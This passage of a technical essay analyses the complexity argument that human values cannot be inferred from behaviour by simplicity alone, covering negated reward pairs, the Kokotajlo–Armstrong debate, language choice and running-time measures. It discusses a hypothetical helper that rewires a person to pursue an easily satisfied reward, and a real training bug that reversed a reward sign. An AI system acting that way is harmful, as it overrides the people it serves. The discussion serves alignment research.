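The number of bits needed can fall further if the mistakes have a common cause. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, produces many different lapses from one formula with one parameter. Suppose one habit, which takes 40 bits to describe, causes all 100 mistakes, while the tastes still follow no pattern and take about 960 bits to list. The shortest program for the policy then has the habit and the list as separate parts and takes 1,419 bits. One extra bit is enough to mark which part contains the mistakes. This brings the intended pair to 1,415 bits, 14 fewer than (p_π, 0).

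That bit could just as well have the other value. If we treat the habit as a taste and the list as a hundred separate mistakes, we get a different pair with the same policy and length. The chocolate auction presents the same difficulty, because the announcer's number has one regular effect on the bidder, which could be either a bias or a pleasure. So even where the excess is tiny, the intended pair may tie with another for shortest.

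### The conjecture about human beings

In the final version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann make the claim about humans more cautiously, as Conjecture 9: if the policy is human and the programming language is reasonable, the intended pair is not close to being the shortest compatible pair. They support this with informal evidence, and the excess is a good way to judge how strong that evidence is.

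They start with anchoring, where people pay more for chocolate after hearing a high number. We call this a bias, unlike paying more for chocolate that tastes better. Both are regular responses to something that happened before the bid, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which one is the bias. This is a reason to think the excess is above zero, but it doesn't make the excess very large. Once we have singled out a regular response, marking it as a bias or a taste takes at most about one bit, so a few hundred biases would take a few hundred bits. It would take many more if the answer changed with the circumstances.

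Armstrong and Mindermann argue that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and that one person may judge the same behaviour differently on different occasions. A short rule is therefore less likely to reproduce those judgements. The intended pair is also less definite, since people who disagree about which acts are mistakes would accept different pairs.

The excess probably has a limit. A person's policy covers every situation, including being asked whether one of their actions was a mistake. A program that has π* could ask this about every action and sort the actions by the answers. If it took 5,000 bits (an invented figure) to word the questions, interpret the answers and build a planner and a reward function from them, the excess would be at most about 5,000 bits for anyone who accepted the result, however many biases the person had. People's judgements vary, so the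 program would need extra bits to specify how to ask and which answers to trust. But 5,000 bits is already far more than any of the wrappers, so this limit is compatible with the conjecture.

The last piece of evidence is that philosophers and economists have long tried to separate what people want from the errors they make, and none of them has produced a simple algorithm that does it.

### Kokotajlo's objection

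The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the argument has two steps. He accepted the first, that some degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, but said the argument had not shown the second, that the intended pair is well above it. Armstrong agreed with this division, and agreed that the first step has much stronger formal support.

Kokotajlo then proposed what he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that no program for producing the policy is shorter than one that runs the intended planner on the intended reward. If so, a degenerate pair would contain the policy, and the policy would contain the intended planner applied to the intended reward. A search through programs in order of length would therefore reach the intended pair first. For example, the intended pair for the maze agent without faults takes 414 bits, and the others take at least 429.

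The hypothesis is compatible with human behaviour being extremely complicated. If a person's policy takes ten million bits, the intended pair would be complex at either ten or eleven million bits, but only eleven million would support the conjecture. As Kokotajlo put it, showing that the intended pair is complex is at best half the argument. This follows from the identity, where K(π) cancels and only the excess matters.

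He also argued that something can contain more information than a policy without being more complex. Every way of generating a policy contains more information than the policy itself, he said, because it also specifies one of the many ways to generate it. He compared this to writing a number as a long row of nines or as "20 digits of nines". The phrase is shorter, but it also contains information about how to spell "digits".

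Armstrong answered that he was comparing programs that must output a planner and a reward function with programs that only have to output a policy, and was not looking inside the program. This seems right, and the identity makes the same comparison. A program for the policy may use a goal somewhere in its calculations, but outputting the goal too adds few bits only if a short instruction can extract it, as one can in the maze. Kokotajlo is right, though, that the extra information may take very few bits, and Armstrong granted that for some pairs it may be only a few symbols.

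### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo objected more broadly that the argument would also count against physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate explanations are possible here too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that E happens, or they could be the whole of E, with laws that do nothing. Both explanations are only slightly longer than the shortest description of E. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists have been looking for them for a long time without finishing. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

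Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen under other circumstances, and that this corresponds to finding the policy. Splitting the policy into a planner and a reward is a further step. With infinite data and unlimited computing power, physicists could solve their problem, but someone observing humans would still have to decide what counts as a mistake.

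Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need their split between laws and initial conditions. If the law is only that E happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing. A physicist with this law would have to say that everything would have gone on as before even if somebody had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet.

The same derivation works for physics:

K(L, C) = K(E) + K(L, C | E*) + O(1).

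If the shortest program for E runs the true laws on the true initial conditions, the excess is near zero and the true pair is shorter than the degenerate ones by the length of a wrapper, as in the maze. So Kokotajlo is right that the existence of short degenerate pairs doesn't show that simplicity fails. But his analogy with physics can't show that the excess is small for human beings, because the excess in psychology is a separate quantity.

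Another participant in the discussion pointed out a reason to expect them to differ. The laws of physics turn each state of the world into the next one, so the history of the universe contains a vast number of examples of the same laws applied to different inputs. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, but we see it do this only once for each agent. This is what went wrong in the empty grid, where 400 bits of planner produced a policy that 74 bits could produce.

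### Where the exchange stopped

Armstrong used an analogy with compressed files to explain why the biases should add length. Suppose file 1 unzips to a picture, plus perhaps a small blank one, and file 2 unzips to the same picture plus a large, detailed one. If both files are as short as possible, and the detailed picture is at least partly independent of the first, then file 2 must be longer. The shared picture stands for the policy, the detailed picture for the table of biases, file 1 for a degenerate pair, and file 2 for the intended pair.

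Kokotajlo objected, correctly, that this begs the question. The argument depends on the pictures being independent. If a short program could draw the second picture from file 1, file 2 would be hardly any longer than file 1. Assuming that the pictures are independent therefore amounts to assuming that K(B | π*) is large, which is what the two of them disagreed about.

The exchange about the lengths ended with Armstrong accepting that there might be a simple way to construct the biases from the policy. But he said this claim needs support, and he took the fact that nobody has found such a way as evidence against it.

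That evidence is weaker than it sounds. The excess is the length of the shortest program that gets the intended pair from π*, and nobody has π* for a human. Researchers have only samples of behaviour, and even with a complete policy, they would need the impossible search described earlier to find its shortest program. A 200-bit rule could exist without anyone having a realistic chance of finding it. (A prior that also counts running time would treat such a rule differently.) The failure shows that no simple rule is easy to find, which is consistent with either a large or a small excess.

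Kokotajlo gave one example in which people seem to use simplicity to judge what somebody wants. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor, but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective causes. We can accept the goal he claims and add a separate excuse for each of these facts, or we can suppose that he wants other people to think he cares, which explains all three. Many of us would believe the shorter explanation. The example shows that simplicity can help people choose between two explanations they already find reasonable. The degenerate pairs are not among the candidates, because nobody would think of proposing them.

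Kokotajlo did not believe his own hypothesis, but defended it as something the paper hadn't ruled out. He suspected that simplicity is insufficient, partly because the simplest account of a human probably won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward. It will have many components, and people will have to argue about which of them an AI should respect as goals and which it should try to improve on.

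Counted in bits, this brings his position close to Armstrong's. If the shortest program for a person's policy had 1,000 components and no rule sorted them into goals and errors, the labels alone would take up to 1,000 bits, while a wrapper that skips the sorting might take ten.

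## Turning bit counts into odds, and the problem of the negated reward

Under a simplicity prior, 30 extra bits make an explanation about a billion times less likely than its rival, so a difference of a few hundred bits matters even when the policy itself takes ten million. To find how probable the intended pair is overall, though, we have to weigh it against all the other compatible pairs together.

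### The share of each pair

Since the behaviour can't separate the compatible pairs, it leaves their relative weights as they were. Bayes' rule only discards all the other pairs and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1:

P(p, R | π) = 2^(−K(p, R)) / Z.

Here Z is the combined weight of all the compatible pairs. Nobody could add up their weights one by one, but Z is about 2^(−K(π)), the weight of the policy itself.

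Z can't be much smaller than that, because (p_π, 0) is one of the pairs. Its description is longer than the policy's only by a fixed-length wrapper, so this pair alone contributes 2^(−K(π)) divided by a constant.

Z can't be much larger either, because of Leonid Levin's coding theorem. If coin tosses supply the bits of a program, an object can come from its shortest program or from any of its longer ones. The theorem shows that the longer programs together are at most a constant factor more probable than the shortest, since an object with a great many long programs also has a short one.

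To apply the theorem, we let the coin tosses produce a pair, then run the pair's planner on its reward function. Every compatible pair gives π, so the probability of getting π this way is at least Z. A short fixed program can run the planner, so by the coding theorem this probability is at most a constant times 2^(−K(π)).

Dividing by Z therefore cancels the bits for the policy and leaves only the excess. Up to a constant factor,

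P(p, R | π) ≈ 2^(−K(p, R | π*)).

Vitányi (2012) points out in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* that the coding theorem has no conditional version under the ordinary definition of conditional probability. A posterior is an ordinary conditional probability, so we can't simply replace π* with π. For a policy of ten million bits, the replacement could change the exponent by about 24 bits, and the probability by a factor of about 17 million.

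Under the formula, each degenerate pair's share depends on its wrapper, not on the agent. With a 10-bit wrapper, the share of (p_π, 0) is about one in a thousand, up to the constant factor, whether the policy takes 400 bits or ten million. Watching the agent for longer doesn't reduce this share relative to the intended pair's.

The intended pair gets a comparable share only if its excess is a few bits. With an excess of 50 bits, its share is about one in 10^15.

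### The odds in the maze

Armstrong and Mindermann say that two pairs are of comparable complexity if their lengths differ by at most c bits, where the observer chooses the constant c. Two such pairs can still have very different probabilities, since a difference of 10 bits already gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the shorter pair.

We can convert the earlier comparisons between the intended pair and (p_π, 0) into odds, which depend on the same assumed bit counts.

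| Agent | Intended pair minus (p_π, 0), in bits | Odds for or against the intended pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze, no mistakes | −15 | 33,000 to 1 for |
| Maze, one habit behind all the mistakes | −14 | 16,000 to 1 for |
| Maze, odd moves sorted by a 20-bit rule | 5 | 32 to 1 against |
| Maze, odd moves sorted case by case | 181 | 3 × 10^54 to 1 against |
| Empty grid | 330 | 2 × 10^99 to 1 against |

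An observer with this prior would be very confident in almost every case, even when wrong. In the third row, a rule only 6 bits shorter would have put the intended pair ahead. If Conjecture 9 is right, humans belong with the agents in the last two rows, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the posterior would favor degenerate solutions.

### One right pair among many

A participant in the debate with Kokotajlo argued that the intended pair is unlikely to be the simplest because it has so many competitors. If N decompositions have about the same complexity as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is about 1/N, which is close to zero because N is large.

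Kokotajlo answered that similar complexity is not the same as equal complexity. Adding a simple twist to a theory T gives a theory T* of similar length, but because T* is a modification of T, a search for the simplest theory would not return T*. If such twists were a problem, he said, Occam's razor would fail in every field. The other participant found this argument appealing for physics with unlimited data, but thought it plainly false for planners and rewards.

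The weights of the shortest programs that produce pairs from π* add up to at most 1. A pair with an excess of at most k bits has a weight of at least 2^(−k), so there can be at most 2^k such pairs. If the intended pair's excess is near zero, all the twisted versions together can outweigh it by at most a constant factor, however many there are.

Suppose instead that a million twisted pairs are each 10 bits longer than the intended one. Each is about 1,000 times less likely, but together they outweigh it by nearly 1,000 to 1. By the counting rule, this can happen only if the intended pair has an excess of about 10 bits. If a million pairs are as short as the intended one or shorter, its excess is at least 20 bits, give or take a constant.

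So the number of close competitors is another way of measuring the excess. The 1/N argument is correct if the intended pair has many competitors of the same length, but whether it does is in dispute. Kokotajlo's reply works if the competitors are twisted versions of the intended pair, which are all a little longer. It doesn't cover unrelated short pairs, such as the one in the empty grid whose crude planner steps straight towards the exit.

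### The pair with both signs reversed

The intended pair beats the degenerate pairs when its excess is near zero. Another competitor, (−p, −R), stays close to the intended pair whatever the excess is. We get it by reversing the signs of both parts of the intended pair.

In the maze, −R gives −1 for the move into the exit and 0.01 for every other move, so an agent with this reward would want to stay in the maze forever. But −p chooses the route with the lowest total reward, which is the shortest route to the exit. On this account, the agent leaves as fast as it can because it wants to stay and plans as badly as possible.

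The negated pair (−p, −R) is always compatible, since −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π. In a c-reasonable language, the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c bits (Armstrong and Mindermann, Proposition 8).

The proof uses the operation F₄, which reverses both signs. In a c-reasonable language it adds at most c bits to any pair, so

K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

This leaves open the possibility that the negated pair is much shorter. But we can apply F₄ to the negated pair as well. Reversing the signs a second time restores the original pair, and this step also adds at most c bits:

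K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c.

Together, the two inequalities give |K(p, R) − K(−p, −R)| ≤ c.

Proposition 7 has no such second half. Going from the intended pair to (p_π, 0) discards the planner and the reward function and keeps only the policy, and none of the basic operations can recover them. So the intended pair can be hundreds of bits longer than (p_π, 0), but not hundreds of bits longer than its own negative in a language where negation takes few bits.

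The two minus signs take 8 bits in the maze, so the negated pair takes 422 bits and the intended pair takes 414. This 8-bit difference gives odds of 256 to 1 in favour of the intended pair. For the agent that makes no mistakes, the negated pair is the most likely alternative so far, 128 times as likely as (p_π, 0).

Proposition 8 doesn't depend on Conjecture 9 or any other claim about human biases. Even if Kokotajlo's Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis were true, and the intended pair were the shortest of all, the negated pair would be at most c bits longer. The worst-case bound on regret paired each reward function with its negative but gave no probability for the negative. Proposition 8 implies that, under a simplicity prior, the negated pair is at least 2^(−c) times as likely as the intended one.

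### Inverted theories in physics

Kokotajlo thought this argument would also prove too much. For any theory X in any field, we can construct a theory b(X), where b is some simple function that inverts parts of X so that the changes cancel out. If simplicity can't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), then by analogy it can't distinguish X from b(X), and Occam's razor would be useless everywhere. It clearly isn't, so he concluded that the argument must be wrong.

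Armstrong's direct reply was only that Occam's razor works in other fields, which shows that this one is different. He gives a better reason in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, where he proposes a rival to general relativity called "Angel General Relativity". In this theory, tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations describe. No experiment could favour either theory, so the odds between them never change. But this doesn't matter in practice, because a physicist who used the angel theory would still get every prediction right.

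Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make the same predictions, and then the odds between them never change either. But an AI could produce vastly different results depending on which one it maximises. A reader of the post illustrated this with somebody who drinks coffee every day. We might suppose they would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, an AI could infer that people want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it, since anyone who tried it would then act as though they wanted it.

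So Kokotajlo is right that inverted theories exist everywhere, and a simplicity prior penalizes them only slightly in every case. But physicists make predictions with the whole theory, so the inverted parts cancel, while a helper takes only the reward function and leaves the planner behind, so nothing cancels the minus sign. Armstrong notes an exception in physics that fits this explanation. Someone who cared about the welfare of angels might act differently depending on which theory they believed, even though both predict the same observations.

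One of Armstrong's readers objected that the minus signs may not correspond to anything in the agent. Suppose a chess program scores each position and picks the move that leads to the highest score. If we flip the sign of every score and make the program pick the lowest, it plays the same moves. We could then run this second program on a computer that stores plus and minus signs the opposite way round. Its wires would carry the same signals as those of an ordinary computer running the original program, so we couldn't tell from the signals which program was running.

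Armstrong agreed that a reward function is an interpretation of an agent. The reader then argued that a person who competently seeks good outcomes could still be physically simpler than one who incompetently seeks bad ones, even if the two descriptions are equally long. That is possible, but an observer would have to examine the person's brain to use this difference, and the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting has only the policy.

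### What an optimiser would do with each reward

Some of the contrived rewards are more dangerous than others. To compare them, we add a pit to the maze. Falling into it subtracts 5 from the reward and ends the trip, and no trip lasts more than 1,000 moves. The agent makes no mistakes and starts 40 moves from the exit, so its true reward for the trip is 1 − 39 × 0.01 = 0.61. Now suppose an optimiser chooses the agent's moves to maximise one of the rewards an observer might have inferred.

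| Reward the optimiser maximises | What it does | True reward for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | takes the shortest route to the exit | 0.61 |
| R_π | copies the agent's own moves | 0.61 |
| 0 | has no reason to prefer any move | anything from −14.99 to 0.61 |
| −R_π | avoids the agent's own move in every cell | −5 or worse |
| −R | wanders for 999 moves, then steps into the pit | −14.99 |

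The optimisers for R_π and −R_π are greedy here, because a far-sighted optimiser could delay the end of the trip to collect more reward.

R_π is the safest of the contrived rewards. An optimiser for R_π copies the person, including their mistakes, so it is useless as a helper but leaves them no worse off. With a reward of 0, the outcome depends entirely on how the optimiser breaks ties. An optimiser for −R_π never leaves the maze, because the agent would always take the final step to the exit. It doesn't look for the pit, though, and may never fall into it.

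No reward function can lead to a worse result than −R, because the best policy for −R is the one that collects the least R. If there were no pit, an optimiser for −R_π would do just as much harm, because it would also keep the agent in the maze for all 1,000 moves.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an accidentally reversed reward. A code change flipped the sign of the reward while researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty term in the training, so the model kept producing natural language while optimizing for the opposite of what people wanted. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when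 training had finished.

### The likeliest reward or the average one

A helper that is unsure about the reward could act on the most likely candidate or take all of them into account. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a helper that wants to lose as little reward as possible on average should follow the best policy for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. This works because the total reward from a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards along the way, so averaging the totals gives the same result as averaging the rewards first.

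None of these papers works out the average for a negated pair, so the following figures are a new calculation using the maze's assumed bit counts. Suppose the intended pair and its negative are the only candidates. A penalty of 8 bits for the negation gives R a probability of 256/257 and −R a probability of 1/257. The average reward is then

(256/257) × R + (1/257) × (−R) = (255/257) × R.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, as Ramachandran and Amir note. The helper therefore takes the shortest route to the exit, as it would if it were certain of R.

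The helper would do the same if the penalty were only 1 bit. The probabilities would then be 2/3 and 1/3, and the average would be R/3, which has the same best policy. The helper shows no caution, even though it gives a probability of 1/3 to the hypothesis that it is doing the worst possible thing. If the two pairs are equally long, the rewards cancel, the average is zero, and the helper has no reason to do anything. If the negated pair is 1 bit shorter, the average is −R/3, and the helper does the most harm it can. Its behaviour depends entirely on whether a minus sign adds length or saves it, which depends on the programming language.

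Choosing the most likely reward gives the same results as averaging in this example, except that the helper has to break the tie when the lengths are equal. The two methods can disagree in other cases. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for choosing the most likely reward, because the average includes reward functions that would lead to behaviour quite unlike what was observed.

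Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always takes it to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 in between, so the agent should always try to go right. Choi and Kim estimated the rewards at the two ends from observations of an agent doing this. Under the average of the posterior distribution over rewards, the optimal action in the leftmost state was the wrong one, even though they had centred the prior on the true values. Under the most probable reward, the optimal action was correct in every state.

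They could use the observed behaviour as the standard because their agent was an expert. When an agent makes mistakes, the best actions under a good reward function should sometimes differ from the agent's, so a mismatch doesn't show that the inferred reward is wrong.

Neither method helps the agent whose odd moves had to be sorted case by case. The likeliest of its pairs is (p_π, 0), so a helper that picks the likeliest reward will be indifferent to everything. In the average, a reward of 0 contributes nothing, so the result depends on the other pairs. But the indifferent planner p_π is compatible with every reward function. Pairing it with a reward for reaching some particular cell takes about 14 bits more than pairing it with 0, or 2,169 bits in total, compared with 2,336 for the intended pair. The agent's behaviour gives no evidence for one of these cells over another, so the average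 depends on which cells are easiest to describe. In many languages a corner would be easier to describe than a cell in the middle, and the helper might take the agent to a corner for that reason alone.

Averaging also lets an unlikely reward determine what the helper does if the helper can score high enough on it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a helper that can either leave a person alone or rewire them to pursue a new reward of the helper's choosing. The helper assigns a small probability to the hypothesis that whatever the rewired person pursues is what they really want. It can then choose a new reward that is very easy to satisfy and hardly conflicts with the old one.

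Suppose, with invented numbers, the person collects 6 if left alone, the most they could get. After rewiring, they would collect 10 if the new reward counts, or 5.99 if the old one does. If the helper gives the new reward a probability of 1/257, the expected reward after rewiring is about 6.006, which is above 6, so it rewires the person. A helper that acted on the most likely reward would leave this person alone. But if the person made mistakes and collected less than they could, even that helper would have a reason to rewire them into a perfect maximiser of the reward they already had.

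## Checking the measure: another language, running time, limits on one part

The bit counts so far depend on one programming language, leave out running time, and include no separate limit on the planner or the reward function. Changing any of these might give the intended pair a clear advantage.

### Why the invariance theorem doesn't settle it

As with the Java-to-LISP compiler, the cost of translating programs limits how far two languages can disagree about complexity. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, states this invariance theorem in the form

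K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V),

where K_U(V) is the number of bits that language U needs to imitate language V. It is the same for every object x.

The choice of language usually matters little for prediction. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in the field treat it as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every choice. This works for the contrived reward for the agent's recorded history, for example, because on the slippery floor its description grows with every step. In any language, that description eventually becomes longer than the intended pair's by more than the length of an interpreter.

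The gap between compatible pairs, by contrast, never grows. Applying the theorem once in each direction shows that a change of language can shift the difference in length between two pairs by up to K_U(V) + K_V(U) bits. With a 5,000-bit interpreter each way, that is 10,000 bits. In the maze examples, the intended pair was at best 15 bits shorter than (p_π, 0) and at worst 330 bits longer, so under the theorem either pair could be the shorter one, depending on the language.

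Armstrong and Mindermann give an extreme case, a language that encodes the intended pair as the string "0". We can easily build such a language by reserving "0" for the intended pair and writing every other program as a "1" followed by the program in an ordinary language.

Müller does the same with a record of a million coin tosses. In an ordinary language, the prior probability of this record is about 2^(−1,000,000). In the rigged language it is over 1/2, and we could bring it as close to 1 as we like by reserving more of the short programs. Translating a program from the ordinary language into the rigged one adds only 1 bit, but translating in the other direction can add about a million bits, because the translation has to include the whole record. These extra bits are the "constant" in the invariance theorem.

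### Ruling out rigged languages

The early version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper used a constant C to cover every small piece of code, and concluded that the degenerate pairs were among roughly the 2^(K(π) + 4C) shortest programs. A NIPS reviewer pointed out that this number is exponential in C and asked for upper bounds on the constants. If C is 50, for example, there could be 2^200 times as many programs shorter than the degenerate pairs as programs shorter than the policy.

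The final version uses c-reasonable languages instead. This is a cleaner condition, but Armstrong and Mindermann still assume that c is small.

The condition rules out the crude rigged language. In that language, for the maze agent that makes no mistakes, the intended pair would take 1 bit and (p_π, 0) would take 430, its usual 429 plus the extra "1". Going from the intended pair to (p_π, 0) would add 429 bits, so c would have to be at least 429.

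A language can be rigged more subtly, with c still low, by making the intended pair a library function that any program can call. For the agent whose odd moves had to be sorted case by case, the intended pair took 2,336 bits without this function and (p_π, 0) took 2,155. With it, the intended pair takes 1 bit. A program for the policy can call the function and run the planner on the reward, which takes perhaps 7 bits, and the 10-bit wrapper brings (p_π, 0) to about 17. The intended pair is then shorter by about 16 bits, and c can stay low because every contrived pair can call the same function.

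Only somebody who already knew the intended pair could write this library. Somebody else could put the negated pair in it instead, and then −R would win in an equally reasonable language.

The intended pair can be at most c bits simpler than a degenerate pair in a c-reasonable language, but there is no limit to how much more complex it can be (Proposition 7). If the intended pair for humans takes hundreds of thousands more bits than a degenerate pair, it will be more complex in every language that doesn't have most of the answer built in, but if it takes only a few more bits, the result could depend on which ordinary language we choose.

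### Some real constants

*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) describes a language simple enough that we can count some of these constants. The language is based on the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function, including numbers. Defining a function and applying a function to an input take 2 bits each. Referring to an input takes 2 bits or more, depending on how many function definitions lie between the reference and the function that takes that input.

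A function that ignores its input is only 2 bits longer than the output it returns, because the definition takes 2 bits. For example, Tromp's program for "false" takes 6 bits, and the program that returns "false" for every input takes 8. We turn a policy into its indifferent planner in the same way, so p_π is only 2 bits longer than π.

Tromp doesn't discuss planners and rewards, but the codes are enough to work out how many bits it takes to turn any compatible pair into (p_π, 0).

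| Code added to the program for the original pair | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Join a planner and a reward function into a new pair | 8 |
| Ignore the reward function given to the new planner | 2 |
| Run the original planner on the original reward | 6 |
| Ignore the state and the action, and return 0 | 11 |
| Total | 27 |

The third line is short because a pair is itself a function in this language. Applying the pair to the function that returns its input unchanged, which takes 4 bits to write, runs the planner on the reward.

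In Tromp's language, then, (p_π, 0) is at most 27 bits longer than the intended pair for any agent. This gives the reviewer an upper bound for one of the four routes. Although 27 bits is small, it allows odds of up to 134 million to 1 in favour of the intended pair. So even a language that most people would call reasonable can allow a confident correct answer, if the excess is close to zero.

The bits for a minus sign are more arbitrary. "True" takes 7 bits in Tromp's language and "false" takes 6. We can make a planner choose the worse of two moves by swapping one of these constants for the other, which makes its program 1 bit longer or shorter, depending on which constant it used before. A difference of one bit decided whether the helper that averaged R and −R did the best thing or the worst.

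Interpreters take more bits than wrappers. Tromp's lambda calculus interpreter, written in the lambda calculus itself, takes 210 bits. An interpreter for combinatory logic, a related language without variables, takes 124 bits. Tromp also cites a universal Turing machine by Roger Penrose whose own code is 5,495 bits long. Leonid Levin had hoped for a complexity measure that would differ from other natural measures by a few hundred bits at most.

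A few hundred bits is tiny compared with a human policy, but it is as large as the differences we calculated for the maze, so switching between two well-designed languages could reverse any of them. But ignoring an input takes 3 bits in combinatory logic instead of 2, so (p_π, 0) stays close to the policy in length in both languages.

### The search for a natural language

If one language were the natural choice, we could use it and ignore the others. Müller tried to define natural languages by how hard they are to imitate. The language with the million coin tosses built in is very hard to imitate, so it should count as unnatural.

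To make this precise, Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal computer. Each bit it reads may change how it treats the rest of its input, so that it behaves like a different computer. Müller followed this random walk through the set of all universal computers. If each computer came up a fixed share of the time in the long run, that share could serve as its natural weight.

Unfortunately, the walk doesn't settle into fixed long-run probabilities. Müller constructed an endless sequence of universal computers in which the i-th turns into the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i), so a walk that starts at the beginning has at least a 28% chance of following the sequence forever. Müller compares this to a computer virus.

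The walk settles down in some smaller sets of computers, but somebody has to choose the set. Müller also found a more general obstacle. If we rename all the outputs of any set of computers by the same computable, one-to-one rule, the new computers imitate one another exactly as the old ones did, so imitation gives no reason to prefer the old names. Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail.

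In our problem, one such renaming swaps every pair (p, R) with (−p, −R). So every language has a twin in which the lengths of the intended pair and the negated pair are swapped. Both pairs give the same policy, so the renaming keeps every compatible pair compatible. If we judge languages only by how they imitate one another, we can't say which twin is the natural one.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much harm a bad language can do. It studies AIXI, an idealised agent that has a simplicity prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, the paper constructs a language that makes AIXI follow that policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. In this language, the prior gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the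 policy and gives no further reward once AIXI departs from it.

AIXI can't learn that the punishment it expects won't come, because the environment that would punish it looks normal as long as AIXI obeys. The invariance theorem limits how many prediction errors a change of language can cause, but Leike and Hutter show that there is no similar limit on how much the change can affect AIXI's actions.

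*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad priors as a problem for AIXI, and suggests exploration as a remedy. If AIXI occasionally disobeyed, it would learn that nothing terrible happens. Someone inferring a person's goals cannot run a similar experiment, because all the compatible pairs predict the same behavior in every situation.

Leike and Hutter also consider accepting only languages that can imitate a chosen reference language, and be imitated by it, in a few bits. They point out that we would then have to choose the reference language. Judging by their figures, the test would also accept some bad languages. The reference language can imitate the one that makes AIXI follow a policy π in about K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) bits, where K(U) is the length of the reference language's interpreter for itself and ε is the expected reward below which AIXI stops following π. Imitation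 in the other direction takes log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 10 if ε is 1/1,000. So if the policy is as simple as "do nothing", the total could be a few hundred bits, about as many as it takes to move between ordinary languages.

### Lewis on natural contents

The philosopher David Lewis offered a different reason to prefer one vocabulary. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Being green is more natural than being "grue", which means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Because strange beliefs and desires can fit a person's behaviour as well as ordinary ones, Lewis proposed that we presume in favour of natural contents. For example, we should presume that someone wants a long life, rather than that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for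 an even number of weeks.

On this view, we should measure complexity in a language that has short words for natural properties. Reaching an exit would then be a simpler goal than doing whatever π prescribes, which would count against R_π. But this language wouldn't count against a reward of 0, which has no content that could be unnatural. Wanting to stay in the maze also seems about as natural as wanting to leave it. Lewis could answer such cases because he also presumed that people are broadly rational, but that presumption is about the planner and doesn't come from simplicity.

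The main objection is that we need a way to tell which properties are natural. For Lewis, the perfectly natural ones are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are natural to the extent that we can define them briefly in those terms. But definitions of friendship and of a contrived rival would both be enormous in those terms, and it isn't obvious that friendship's would be much shorter. Comparing the lengths of definitions also requires choosing a language to write them in, which brings back the original problem. Simply declaring ordinary human concerns natural would be a normative assumption about what people can reasonably want.

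### Charging for running time

Ignoring running time seems to favor (p_g, R_π), because the greedy planner checks the reward for every possible action, and each check runs the whole policy. In the maze, the planner runs the policy four times for each move.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider two measures that include running time. If l is the length of a program and t is the number of steps it takes to run the planner on the reward, then

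Kt(p, R) = min [ l(planner) + l(reward) + log₂ t ],

KT(p, R) = min [ l(planner) + l(reward) + t ].

The minimum is over all programs that compute the planner and the reward function. Doubling the running time adds 1 bit under Kt, which derives from work by Levin, while every step adds 1 bit under KT.

Proposition 7 still holds for (p_π, 0) under both measures (Proposition 10). The indifferent planner does not use the reward, so running it takes about as long as running the policy.

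For (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), Armstrong and Mindermann need another assumption, that a planner can read the source code of the reward function. Ordinarily, it can only ask for the reward of a given action in a given state. With this assumption, they can avoid the repeated runs in two steps:

1. They write R_π as a program W(α), where α is the program for the policy and W is the short code that compares a proposed action with α's choice.
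2. They modify the greedy planner so that it first checks whether the reward program has the form W(α). If it does, the planner runs α once and takes the action that α returns. If it doesn't, the planner compares the rewards of all the actions as usual.

The modified planner always chooses the same action as the greedy planner, since the action that α returns is the only one with a reward of 1, so it is still p_g as a function from rewards to policies. Its program is slightly longer, but it runs the policy only once per move. The same trick works with both signs reversed.

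Suppose that in the maze, the path search takes 1,000 steps per cell and a lookup table takes 20. Producing all 10,000 moves then takes 10 million steps with the search and 200,000 with the table. We ignore the few steps that the wrappers take.

| Pair | Length in bits | Steps | Kt | KT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended pair | 414 | 10,000,000 | 437 | 10,000,414 |
| (p_π, 0), using path search | 429 | 10,000,000 | 452 | 10,000,429 |
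| (p_g, R_π), without the trick | 474 | 40,000,000 | 499 | 40,000,474 |
| (p_π, 0), using a lookup table | 20,010 | 200,000 | 20,028 | 220,010 |

Under Kt, the extra assumption hardly matters. Computing every move four times adds only 2 bits, so the complexity of (p_g, R_π) would stay close to the policy's even if planners couldn't read source code. Even with a million possible actions, the repetition would add only about 20 bits.

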